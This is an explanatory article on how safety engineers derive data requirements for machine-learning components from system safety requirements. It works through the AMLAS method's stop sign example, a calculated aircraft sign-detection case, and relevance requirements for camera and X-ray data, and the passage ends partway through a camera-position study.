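# Deriving data requirements from safety requirements for machine-learning components

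## Hazards, learned components and what a data requirement is

In safety engineering, a data requirement states a characteristic that a data set must have so that engineers can use it to build or test a machine-learning (ML) model that meets its safety requirements. Such requirements matter for components like the pedestrian detector in a car or the program that reads X-ray images in a hospital. Developers collect examples instead of writing out the behaviour of these components line by line, and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs roughly match the examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that ML development typically uses representative data sets in place of detailed software specifications. Engineers who want some control over what the model learns therefore have to exert part of that control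 through the data, and they have to put their requirements for the data in writing if other people are to check them.

### Hazards, safety requirements and safety cases

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. With an electric garage door, for example, one hazard is that the door keeps closing while somebody stands underneath. Safety engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide how much of that risk is acceptable. A system safety requirement then states what the whole system must do, or not do, to keep the risk within that limit. For the door, it might be: "A closing door shall stop within a quarter of a second of a person or animal entering its path." This requirement would be the same whether the manufacturer fitted a light beam, a pressure strip or a camera with a learned detector.

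The manufacturer also has to convince somebody else, perhaps a regulator, that the system is safe. It does so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The common definition, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) also adopts, adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". In *Explicate ’78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) object to these adjectives because a bad safety case is still a safety case, and readers find out whether it is valid only by evaluating it.

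The top claim for the garage door would be that it is safe in ordinary domestic use. Below that would be narrower claims, such as that the door stops in time and that the sensor covers the whole opening, each supported by test records. The case would also list its assumptions, which are statements it relies on without argument. One might be that the installer mounted the sensor at the height given in the manual.

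### How ordinary software gets from a requirement to code

A programmer needs more detail than a system safety requirement gives. Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gives an aviation example in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019). Thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. An engineer must define "on the ground" before code can test for it. The definition might require signals from two switches that sense weight on the main undercarriage struts. Because a switch can break, the engineer also accepts a signal from just one switch if a wheel is turning above a threshold speed. But the aircraft can land on one strut in a crosswind, and its wheels may slide without turning on a wet runway. The engineer must decide how to handle each of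 these cases and write the decision down.

Software standards usually divide requirements into two levels. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) describes high-level requirements as "what is required" and low-level requirements as "how to implement" it. Low-level requirements often contain pseudo-code or formulae, to leave the coder as little as possible to interpret.

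Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, trace a drone's requirements from the system level down to the low level. (DO-178C is the main guidance document for airborne software.) The first of their 19 system requirements is to detect traffic within the surveillance volume, the region of air that the sensors cover. The matching high-level requirement, HLR_001, has almost the same wording. It then splits into nine low-level requirements, which are specific enough for a programmer to implement. Under LLR-001, a function named TrafficDetection reads the sensor inputs when the sensor status is active. LLR-002 gives the rules for checking that the detection range and the horizontal and vertical angles lie within safe limits.

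The team could also check the written requirements before any code existed. They translated the high-level requirements into a formal language and ran a program that searches for counterexamples. It found a scenario in which the system identified a collision threat but made no avoiding manoeuvre. The team traced this to two vaguely worded requirements and rewrote them, and the repeated search found no counterexample. Later they linked the low-level requirements to functions in the source code and ran 44 test cases drawn from the requirements, all of which passed.

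This was a demonstration and had not been certified. The team left full integration testing for later, and an early run exercised only 62% of the statements in one source file. Still, a reviewer could take a function in the code and look up the sentence it was meant to satisfy.

### Learning from examples

Suppose the garage-door manufacturer chooses the camera. The developers will probably use supervised learning, in which each training example has two parts, a sample *x* (here an image) and a label *y* (here "person" or "no person"). Paterson and colleagues write the training set as *n* such pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), and assume that some unknown function *f* produced every label from its sample. One frame from an ordinary high-definition camera contains more than six million numbers, which is partly why nobody writes *f* by hand. The aim of training is to find a function *h*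 that approximates *f*. A loss function measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the true ones, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss.

A model that matches its training examples may still do badly on new images. One possible cause is overfitting, where the model fits incidental details of the training set, such as the pattern on one garage floor. Developers want the model to generalise, meaning to perform well on data it was not trained on, and they have to hold some data back to measure this. Hawkins and colleagues require three separate sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for the developers' own testing, and verification data, which the developers do not see, for independent testing.

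ML developers use "validation" for the frequent checks they make while tuning a model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that in software engineering the same word means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is a miss: a person stands in the doorway and the detector reports nobody. A false positive is a false alarm. On the garage door a miss can injure someone, while a false alarm leaves the door open. Say the test images show 200 people, and the detector finds 190 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Two ratios describe the result:

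- Recall is the share of real people that the detector finds: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 190 ÷ 200 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are right: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 190 ÷ 210, or about 90%.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision, so someone has to decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each miss avoided.

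Many detectors also draw a box around each object. To score a box, developers divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the predicted one sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. A perfect match scores 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Developers then choose the minimum score a detection needs to count as correct.

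None of these figures measures safety directly. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 and misreading it as 70 each count as one error, but the second is far more dangerous.

### Why a learned component has no low-level requirements

To write low-level requirements for the garage camera, an engineer would have to define a person in terms of pixel values, and the definition would have to cover a crouching child, a man in a dark coat at dusk and someone half hidden behind a bicycle. Banks and Ashmore remark that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour, ML would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related job.

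The training algorithm is ordinary software, and developers can take it through both levels of requirements in the usual way. Only the trained model's behaviour lacks low-level requirements. The model's parameters completely determine that behaviour, but training produces them. Nobody writes a given parameter to satisfy a given requirement, and in general nobody can review it against one. Banks and Ashmore treat the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements.

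Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying on the examples alone, though appealing, fails where safety is at stake, because safety incidents are rare. A few thousand ordinary pictures of garages will probably not include a child ducking under a closing door. Nobody has a reason to notice that such scenes are missing unless somebody has written down that the data must contain them.

### What counts as a data requirement

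An ML safety requirement restates a system safety requirement in measurable terms for a learned model. In AMLAS, ML safety requirements always cover performance, such as a minimum recall, and robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for example because of flooded roads or a faulty sensor. Data requirements follow from these and specify the characteristics the data must have so that developers *can* create a model that meets them.

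The data only have to be good enough to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee such a model.

Several other kinds of statement look much like data requirements. The garage door gives an example of each.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirement | "The development data shall include images of crouching children in the doorway in daylight, at dusk and under the garage lamp." | A characteristic of the data, with a reason that leads back to a hazard |
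| ML safety requirement | "The model shall detect crouching children in the doorway with a recall of at least 99%." | The model's output |
| General data quality attribute | "The data shall be complete." | A virtue of data in general; nobody can check it before deciding what the data must cover |
| Labelling instruction | "Draw the box around the whole child, and guess at any part you cannot see." | The work of the person who labels |
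| Data set | "Use the 12,000 images from the March collection." | One particular collection, which may or may not have the right characteristics |

Data requirements are hardest to distinguish from labelling instructions. For example, Hawkins and colleagues give an accuracy requirement that a pedestrian's position be recorded, when labelling, as the part of the body closest to the roadway. This reads like an instruction, but it can still serve as a data requirement because an inspector can check whether the finished labels comply. It also derives from an ML safety requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, which means little until everyone measures from the same point on the body.

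Confusing the requirement with the data set can make gaps in the data harder to identify. Many data sets can meet the same data requirements, and AMLAS has developers keep a log of the choices that led to theirs. One of its examples concerns JAAD, an open data set of pedestrians with extensive labelling but a limited range of road crossings. A team that had specified only "use JAAD" would have no written requirement against which to check for missing crossings.

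### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York's method for building a safety case for an ML component. In the first stage, engineers set the scope by examining the system, its safety requirements and its surroundings, then allocating to the component the requirements it must help to meet. In the second, they turn these into ML safety requirements and check through expert review or simulation that they keep the original intent. In the third, data management, developers write the data requirements, explain in a data requirements justification report why these are sufficient, then gather and check the three data sets. The fourth stage is model learning. In the fifth, verification, testers try the model on the data its developers have not seen, and sometimes add mathematical proof. In the sixth, deployment,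 engineers integrate the model into the real system and test it there. Each stage ends with a piece of safety argument built on a template, and together these pieces make up the component's safety case. A bad result at any point can send the team back to an earlier stage. The method mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before the system goes into use, and Paterson and colleagues add that they have in mind conventional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

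### Where the four properties came from

AMLAS requires developers to consider four properties when they write data requirements: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The list comes from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues, who divided the life of an ML component into four stages and drew from the research literature a set of "desiderata", or desirable properties, for the products of each. For data they arrived at these:

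- Relevance is the degree to which the data match the intended operating environment and sensors. German road signs fail on this count if the car is to drive in the UK.
- Completeness is the degree to which the data cover the stated dimensions of variation and their combinations. A dimension of variation is a feature of the operating conditions, such as rain, whose changes may affect the model's output.
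- Balance is the distribution of samples over the classes and features in a data set.
- Accuracy is the degree to which samples and their labels reflect the truth. It is a property of the data and should not be confused with the accuracy of the model.

Completeness and balance overlap, but Ashmore and colleagues judge completeness by comparing the data set with the world in which the system will work, and balance by the data set's internal make-up. They also class relevance as a validation question, because it concerns real-world behaviour, and the other three properties as verification questions. They drew the list from other people's research, and nobody has proved that four properties are enough. AMLAS allows for this by having developers justify, in the safety case, the types of data requirement they chose to consider.

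### The comparison with ordinary software

The drone team could derive each low-level requirement from the one above it, verify it, and trace it up to the system and down to the code. It is less clear whether engineers can do the same with data requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, caution that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to ML because it depends so heavily on data. Banks and Ashmore judge that current ML practice can adequately satisfy only two of five widely used principles of software safety: identifying safety requirements at the system level, and matching the degree of confidence to the risk. The three it cannot adequately satisfy include keeping the intent of a requirement as engineers break it down.

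Ordinary software is an imperfect standard of comparison too. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and looked for the reasons why requirements that pass the prescribed checks count as a satisfactory refinement of the system's requirements. For the least critical software the document covers, they found no explanation in the guidance or its supporting material.

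## From a vehicle safety requirement to data requirements: the stop sign example

Paterson and colleagues work through one example, from a hypothetical car that must obey traffic signs to five requirements on images of road signs, so a reader can look for the reason behind each step. The car's video camera feeds a learned object detector, which draws boxes around objects and assigns each box a class. An object database tracks the objects over time, and a decision component works out when to brake.

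AMLAS takes the system safety requirements as given, because the hazard analysis behind them belongs to the wider safety process. Here the starting requirement is that the vehicle obeys all traffic signs. Paterson and colleagues narrow it to stop signs, which the car must recognise early enough to come to a safe halt. From that they derive ten requirements at three levels:

| Applies to | Label | Requirement, in short |
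|---|---|---|
| Detector | SR1 | Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| Detector | SR2 | Less than a 1% probability, in each frame, of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists |
| Detector | SR3 | Locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres |
| Model | MLR1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs |
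| Model | MLR2 | The same score over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |
| Data | DR1 | Images sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera |
| Data | DR2 | Only road signs found on UK roads |
| Data | DR3 | Boxes that contain the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Data | DR4 | Equal numbers of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code, the UK's official guide for road users |
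| Data | DR5 | Samples for each viable combination of the six features in MLR2 |

### From the car to the detector

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. To set a numerical limit on this risk, somebody first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the frame rate and the decision component's rules determine how many frames the machine-learning component must detect the sign in. The car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road determine how far away it must detect the sign.

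This method is sensible, but Paterson and colleagues give no tolerable miss rate, sign count, frame rate or speed, so a reader cannot recompute the 95% or the 80 metres. The tolerable miss rate would still be a judgement even if a team calculated everything else.

The step from the recipe to SR1 also loses information, because the recipe starts from a probability per *sign* and SR1 sets a percentage of *frames*. How the two relate depends on how the misses are spread. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a test set has 20 stop signs with 60 frames of each, about what a camera records over 80 metres at 30 mph and ten frames a second. The detector finds 19 of the signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth, which stands behind a hedge.

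- Frames with a stop sign: 20 × 60 = 1,200
- Frames with a detection: 19 × 60 = 1,140
- Score pooled over frames: 1,140 ÷ 1,200 = 95%

The detector meets SR1, but the car drives through one stop sign in twenty because the detector misses that sign in all 60 of its frames. If the same 5% of frames were missed independently, the chance of missing a sign in all 60 frames would be 0.05⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10⁷⁸. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because an obstruction such as a hedge still hides the sign a tenth of a second later.

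SR1 refers to "any stop sign", so a strict reader could apply the 95% to each sign separately, and the detector above would then fail. Testers could apply that reading only if the data recorded which frames show the same physical sign, and none of the five data requirements includes this.

SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, or may provoke another driver into overtaking suddenly. Paterson and colleagues again describe the analysis without giving numbers. At ten frames a second, a limit of 1% per frame would permit around 360 false detections an hour. SR2 is therefore adequate only if the decision component ignores isolated detections, and the safety case would have to record that as an assumption.

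SR3 deals with signs that the detector finds but puts in the wrong place. For example, a stop sign may apply only to vehicles leaving a motorway, and a car that stopped for it on the main carriageway could cause an accident. The 1.2 metres depends on how roads and signs are laid out in the car's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to operate. Paterson and colleagues add that researchers are still working on how to assure that an ODD description is complete.

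### From the detector to the model

Developers of object detectors commonly report mean average precision (mAP). To calculate average precision for one class, they lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 1. They then average the scores over all classes, and sometimes also over several minimum overlaps between the predicted box and the true one. Paterson and colleagues choose mAP because it combines misses, false alarms and location, the subjects of SR1, SR2 and SR3, in one measure.

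Putting three things into one number makes it impossible to read them back out. Take a detector that finds stop signs in 90% of frames and never raises a false alarm. Its precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.9, where the curve ends, so its average precision is 0.90. It meets MLR1 and fails SR1. In the example with 20 signs, a detector could miss two of them entirely and still pass. (This arithmetic is not in the paper either.)

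Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the 0.90 by showing that a model which meets it also satisfies the three detector requirements. For SR3, they suggest estimating real distances from the development images and showing that a box with too little overlap for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this check would show that every box that fails MLR1 also breaks SR3. For safety, developers instead need to know the converse, that every box that breaks SR3 also fails MLR1.

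That may be hard to show. Suppose the car estimated distance from the size of the box, and the detector drew a box 10% too small in both directions around a sign 80 metres away. The overlap score would be 0.81, which many developers would count as a correct detection, but the car would estimate that the sign was about 89 metres away. A car that measured distance another way would not have this problem, so the justification depends on the rest of the system.

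In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues warned that relying too heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Splitting mAP back into its parts would help only to a limited extent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work showing that recall, whether high or low, does not directly indicate whether operation is safe. They also cite a proposal to adjust such metrics for sample size and for how well the test data cover the conditions of use. In the stop sign example, the developers later compare candidate models directly on SR1 and SR2, and rerun their tests on the car's hardware to check all three detector requirements. These checks could catch a model that passes on mAP alone. But by then the team has already written its data requirements from MLR1 and MLR2 and collected the data.

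MLR2 requires the same score when conditions change. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare is absent or comes from one of three angles, and ambient light is normal, bright or dark. Obscuration is none, 10% or 50%, and damage is none, minor or severe. Domain experts supply these ranges, and the safety case has to justify them.

MLR2's list of features omits distance and viewing angle, although both mattered a step earlier. SR1 applies at up to 80 metres, and Paterson and colleagues say that setting SR3 requires an understanding of sign orientations. MLR2 also requires the score to hold "over" the features without saying whether it must hold at every level. If it only has to hold on average, a test set consisting mostly of dry days could hide poor results in heavy rain.

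### What Activity 6 requires

Activity 6 of AMLAS takes the ML safety requirements as input and produces the data requirements and the data requirements justification report. The 2021 guidance marks rules with "shall" and uses notes and examples only to clarify. A team has to consider relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and state its assumptions about the operating environment and the data features needed to represent it. Completeness requirements have to refer to measurable dimensions of the operating domain, which the team can take from the ML safety requirements or the description of the operating environment. Hawkins and colleagues expect the justification to need an analysis of whether the data will preserve the intent of the ML safety requirements, perhaps with expert review and statistics.

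The guidance has no procedure for getting from the input to the outputs, so a team has to think of candidate requirements under the four headings and then argue that it has thought of enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins make a similar criticism of the previous step, writing that AMLAS clarifies what a team needs to demonstrate but lacks detailed methods for defining ML safety requirements, criteria for assessing them and ways of demonstrating their traceability. Richard Hawkins is also the first author of the AMLAS guidance.

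### Where the five data requirements come from

DR5 has the clearest origin. MLR2 lists six features with their levels, and DR5 requires images of every viable combination, of which there are at most 1,728. A reader who disagrees with DR5 can trace the disagreement to that list. Somebody still has to judge which combinations are viable and how many images of each are enough, since DR5 doesn't specify a number.

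DR1 follows from the system description, which identifies the camera, and DR2 follows from the description of where the car will drive. Both make sense, but neither follows from MLR1 or MLR2, so a team using only the formal inputs of Activity 6 could not derive them. The team in the example uses images from a different camera and argues that they satisfy DR1 because the camera's performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. Whether the images are "sufficiently representative" is a matter of judgement, because neither SR1 nor MLR1 indicates how much difference between cameras the detector can tolerate.

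DR3 has a plausible link to SR3, because a model that learns from badly placed boxes will probably put signs in the wrong place. But DR3 leaves out the 1.2 metres. It also sets no upper limit on the size of a box, so a labeller could draw every box twice as wide as the sign and still comply.

DR4 does not follow from any hazard in the example. MLR1 and all three detector requirements concern stop signs, but DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. Its only visible source is a general remark by Paterson and colleagues that data sets would ideally contain the same number of samples for every class. They add that the samples of most interest for safety are often the hardest to obtain, and that balance requirements should therefore ensure a *sufficient* number for each class. DR4 requires equal numbers instead, so a data set with only ten images of each sign would satisfy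 it.

One reason for equal numbers is that training on imbalanced data can make a model perform poorly on rare classes, and the car has to obey signs other than stop signs too. But Paterson and colleagues do not make this argument for DR4, and it would justify a minimum for each sign more readily than equality. The team in the example meets DR4 partly by merging several wildlife warning signs into one class, which is harmless only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way.

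It is also useful to start from the detector requirements and look for the data each one calls for. SR1 calls for stop signs at distances up to 80 metres. A collection photographed entirely from 15 metres could satisfy DR2 to DR5, and would fail DR1 only on a generous reading of "representative". SR2 calls for pictures of things that are *not* stop signs. Paterson and colleagues themselves name trees and advertising boards as objects that a detector might mistake for one, yet no data requirement mentions them. Two more requirements would fill these gaps:

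- "The development data shall include stop signs at distances throughout the range in which the car must detect them, up to 80 metres."
- "The development data shall include roadside objects that resemble stop signs, such as red advertising boards, in scenes without a stop sign."

Paterson and colleagues offer their five requirements as examples, so a real team would presumably write more. They also list two open questions that match the weak points in the chain: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, and how to justify, from a safety perspective, the properties that AMLAS requires of data.

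### A derivation with the numbers filled in

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a similar problem for aircraft and shows nearly all of the arithmetic. A learned detector uses images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft to find the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport, and helps to warn the crew. Pilots are supposed to see the signs for themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor, and aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to allocate missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. It assumes that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so it halves this figure to get a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

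Pai then gets from the target to the data in four steps.

1. **Images available.** The system has 12 images in which to recognise a sign. This figure comes from a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of three seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a detection distance of 85 metres. (The aircraft would travel about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or a little over a second.)
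2. **Voting rule.** The system confirms a sign when it detects one in at least 6 of the 12 images. Seven misses therefore mean a missed sign.
3. **Misses per image.** If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the probability of at least seven misses is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ. Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The sum reaches the target when *p* is about 0.124. Pai requires at most 0.1, which is the same as a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.
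4. **Number of samples.** Testers can only estimate *p*, and the estimate improves with more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of independent samples needed to keep the error within a tolerance *ε*, except with probability *δ*: at least ln(2/*δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²). Pai sets *δ* at 0.001 and *ε* at 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1. The answer is 26,393 samples.

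This data requirement, unlike any in the stop sign example, was calculated from a hazard. If the regulator tightened the safety target, an engineer could work out how many more images to collect. The result still depends heavily on *δ* and *ε*, which are set by judgement. Doubling the tolerance, for example, would cut the number of samples to about 6,600. The result also depends on the probability model. An earlier assessment of the same system used a different distribution and accepted a miss probability of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. By Pai's formula, that combination would miss signs about twice as often as the target allows.

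The calculation addresses only two characteristics of the data, quantity and representativeness. The 26,393 samples must come from a distribution that represents the operating environment, and Pai relies on a well-defined ODD to determine what counts as representative. The method does not specify how to draw bounding boxes or ensure adequate coverage of rare conditions. If one image in 10,000 shows a sign half covered by snow, a representative sample of this size will contain two or three such images. Pai leaves robustness and false alarms to future work, and acknowledges that omitting false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

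The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Pai accepts that successive images of one sign are correlated, but argues that engineers may use the assumption to set the requirements as long as nobody uses it to verify them. Pai also argues that a component that meets the requirements will meet the target whatever pattern its errors follow. The second claim is too strong if it rests on the per-image figures. The detector discussed earlier, which sees 19 out of 20 signs in all their images and the twentieth in none, has a per-image miss probability of 0.05, half of what Pai permits. Its probability of missing a sign is also 0.05, which is 250 times the target.

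Pai's first requirement would expose this detector, because it applies the 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly to missed signs, and Pai wants testers to check all the requirements on realistic, correlated images. But to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, testers would need a different kind of data: about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign, with no misses. (This figure follows from the target and is not Pai's.) That many encounters would be much harder to collect than 26,393 images, which could in principle come from a few thousand encounters if the images didn't have to be independent.

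### Other ways to arrive at data requirements

Practitioners have asked for help with this step. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022) reports interviews with ten experts, mainly from the automotive industry, about selecting training data for functions such as automatic emergency braking. The experts had no guidelines for choosing data and no metrics for deciding whether the data were varied enough. They also had trouble applying safety requirements to data and often worked without a clear definition of the conditions of use. Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the same problems arise in the stop sign example.

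Part of the trouble may be the order in which ML developers usually work. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts the dominant approach in ML, which assumes that somebody has already collected the data, with safety engineering, which requires people to specify what data to collect and how good it must be. They often do this in rounds, collecting and analysing an initial set before they continue.

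Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed the published methods for specifying ML safety requirements. Pai comments that the survey does not specifically address how to derive those requirements from system safety objectives, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins themselves report few systematic attempts to do so. Some of the methods they surveyed set requirements for the model but not for its data. One robustness requirement, for instance, is that the model should still recognise an object after a change to the image if a human driver can. Unlike MLR2, this gives a reason for choosing one range of blur or rotation over another, but a team would still have to work out what images to collect.

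A few methods in the survey do extend to the data, though most of them start from something other than a hazard. SEMKIS-DL is a specialised language that links a customer's requirements to the construction of a data set and to the model's performance metrics. Barzamini and Rahimi address the problem that words such as "sufficient" mean little without something to compare the data with. They build a benchmark by searching texts about a domain for relevant concepts and their variations, and then check how many of these the data set contains. For stop signs, such a search might find temporary signs held by road workers, which nobody in the example thought of, but it would not show how dangerous it is to miss one.

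Dey and Lee, of Ajou University in South Korea, focus on who decides that data are good enough. Their 2023 framework has three layers, which guide the people involved in a project from the model's purpose and problem domain to written data requirements. It includes a template meant to make each requirement verifiable. Experts then examine the data and give their opinions on whether each requirement holds. Dey and Lee tried the framework on CityPersons, a data set of street scenes for pedestrian detection, in what they call a preliminary case study. The doctoral thesis *EviDent-ML* (2025) develops the approach further.

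To combine the opinions, they use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an expert leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose one expert gives 0.6 to "the images cover heavy rain well enough" and leaves 0.4 undecided. A second gives 0.5 to the same claim and 0.2 to its opposite, and leaves 0.3 undecided. The standard rule multiplies the two sets of numbers, discards the 0.12 that falls on contradictory pairs and rescales the rest, giving about 0.77 for the claim, 0.09 against it and 0.14 undecided. The combined belief in the claim is higher than either expert's own. This is reasonable if they examined the data separately, but if both relied on the same spreadsheet, the rule counts one piece of evidence twice.

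Dey and Lee's method therefore produces a figure for confidence in the data, which neither AMLAS nor Pai's method does. But the figure measures only how strongly experts believe that the data meet a requirement, not whether the requirement was the right one. For DR4, the method could give near-certainty that the data contain equal numbers of every sign without strengthening the link between equal numbers and a hazard.

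More recent work starts from the requirements. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses goal models, which break a broad aim into smaller ones, to find data requirements. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), by researchers at The Open University and Queen's University in Canada, presents a framework called REAL that develops requirements for the system, the model and the data together. Its users look at how the system fails, explore alternative requirements, and keep the refinements traceable. The researchers demonstrate it on an example from autonomous driving. REAL comes closest to how a team might repair the stop sign chain. If the team found that the car drives past a sign behind a hedge, it could rewrite SR1 to count signs, add the distance to MLR2, or ask for more images of half-hidden signs. It would have to decide which of the three levels was at fault.

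## Relevance and accuracy: requirements on each sample

A team that decides to add images of half-hidden stop signs must also decide what makes each image acceptable. The image should be relevant, meaning that it looks like something the car's own camera could record, and accurate, meaning that its label is right. An inspector can check most of this from the image, its label and the record of where it came from, but can't tell from one image whether the collection has enough half-hidden signs.

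A few faults show up only when somebody compares samples. Each reading from a slowly drifting seismometer looks normal, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest collecting data for an earthquake detector from several sensors and locations.

### Where relevance requirements come from

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, wrote relevance requirements for a self-driving car that must stop when somebody is using a pedestrian crossing. They started from three facts about the car. (The images in the right-hand column are illustrations and are not all from the paper.)

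| Fact about the car | Requirement, in short | An image that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It has a stereo camera that takes images of 1,280 by 960 pixels | The format of each sample is representative of what the car's sensors capture | A photograph taken with a fisheye lens |
| The camera sits above the rear-view mirror | Each sample shows a road from a vehicle, with the sensor in a representative position | A view from a drone |
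| It drives in the UK | Crossings are of a type found on UK roads, and pedestrians are of a type that may use them | A crossing with North American markings |

The format requirement exists because camera lenses can differ in how much they distort the picture, darken its corners and add colour fringes. Gauerhof and colleagues want the sensors used in training and on the road to be "not materially different", but they don't define a material difference. The position requirement also depends on the vehicle. FutureLearn's *Machine Learning Data Sets*, a University of York course text, compares the view from the windscreen of an articulated truck with the view from a sports car.

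AMLAS gives a similar example for a component that makes diagnoses from X-ray images in UK hospitals. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring each sample to be representative of images from machines of types A, B and C, the types those hospitals use. This excludes artefacts left by image processing in foreign machines. If most of the images of one disease came from a clinic abroad, a model could learn to recognise that clinic's machine instead of the disease.

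Matching the type of machine may not be enough to make an image relevant. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) found that X-ray scanners differ in how their sensors respond to exposure and in the display settings that radiologists prefer. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) reports that image noise and processing affect AI that looks for lung nodules in ways that the metadata in the image files do not reveal. An inspector who reads "type A" in a file header could therefore accept an image unlike those the hospital produces. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues partly address this by asking that the component's description define the allowable configurations of each machine as well as the types. A relevance requirement could refer to that list, but somebody would still have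 to measure noise and sharpness in the images.

Who operates the scanner can also affect whether a sample is relevant. If non-medical staff collect scans away from the hospital, Hawkins and colleagues accept the samples as relevant only with an argument that neither the surroundings nor the staff's experience affects them.

In the stop sign example, the team's images come from Germany, although DR2 allows only signs found on UK roads. The team searches for images that contain other signs and removes them. This satisfies DR2, which applies only to the signs and not to the rest of the scene. But traffic in Germany keeps to the right, so most of the remaining signs are on the opposite side of the road from where the car will usually encounter them. Mirroring the images would move the signs but reverse their lettering. Whether the side of the road makes a difference depends on the detector, and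 the team could find out by testing it on British images.

### A relevant sample and a representative set

AMLAS requires *each sample* to be "representative", which can be confusing because in statistics only a set of samples can be representative. A set is representative when its make-up matches that of the population it came from.

Every image in a set of 10,000 X-rays can meet the requirement without the set being representative. If all the images come from type A machines but half the scans in UK hospitals come from type B, a model trained on the set may do badly on half the patients. A set can also over-represent rare events. A picture of a child ducking under a closing garage door is highly relevant to the door's detector, but a collection with hundreds of such pictures does not represent what happens in front of a garage in an ordinary year.

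The requirement on each sample would be clearer without the word: "Each image shall come from a machine of type A, B or C in one of the listed configurations." The team can then put the proportions of A, B and C in a separate requirement on the whole set.

### What a change of sensor or site costs

To decide how close a match has to be, engineers need to know how much a mismatch reduces performance. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) measured this for camera position. In a driving simulator, they fitted two sets of six cameras to the same virtual car. One set was positioned as on an SUV. The other was closer together and 50 cm lower, as on a subcompact car. The lenses, traffic and weather were identical, so only the position could explain a difference in results. They trained six 3D detectors, which estimate where objects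 are in space, on 700 scenes from one set of cameras and tested them on 150 scenes from the other.

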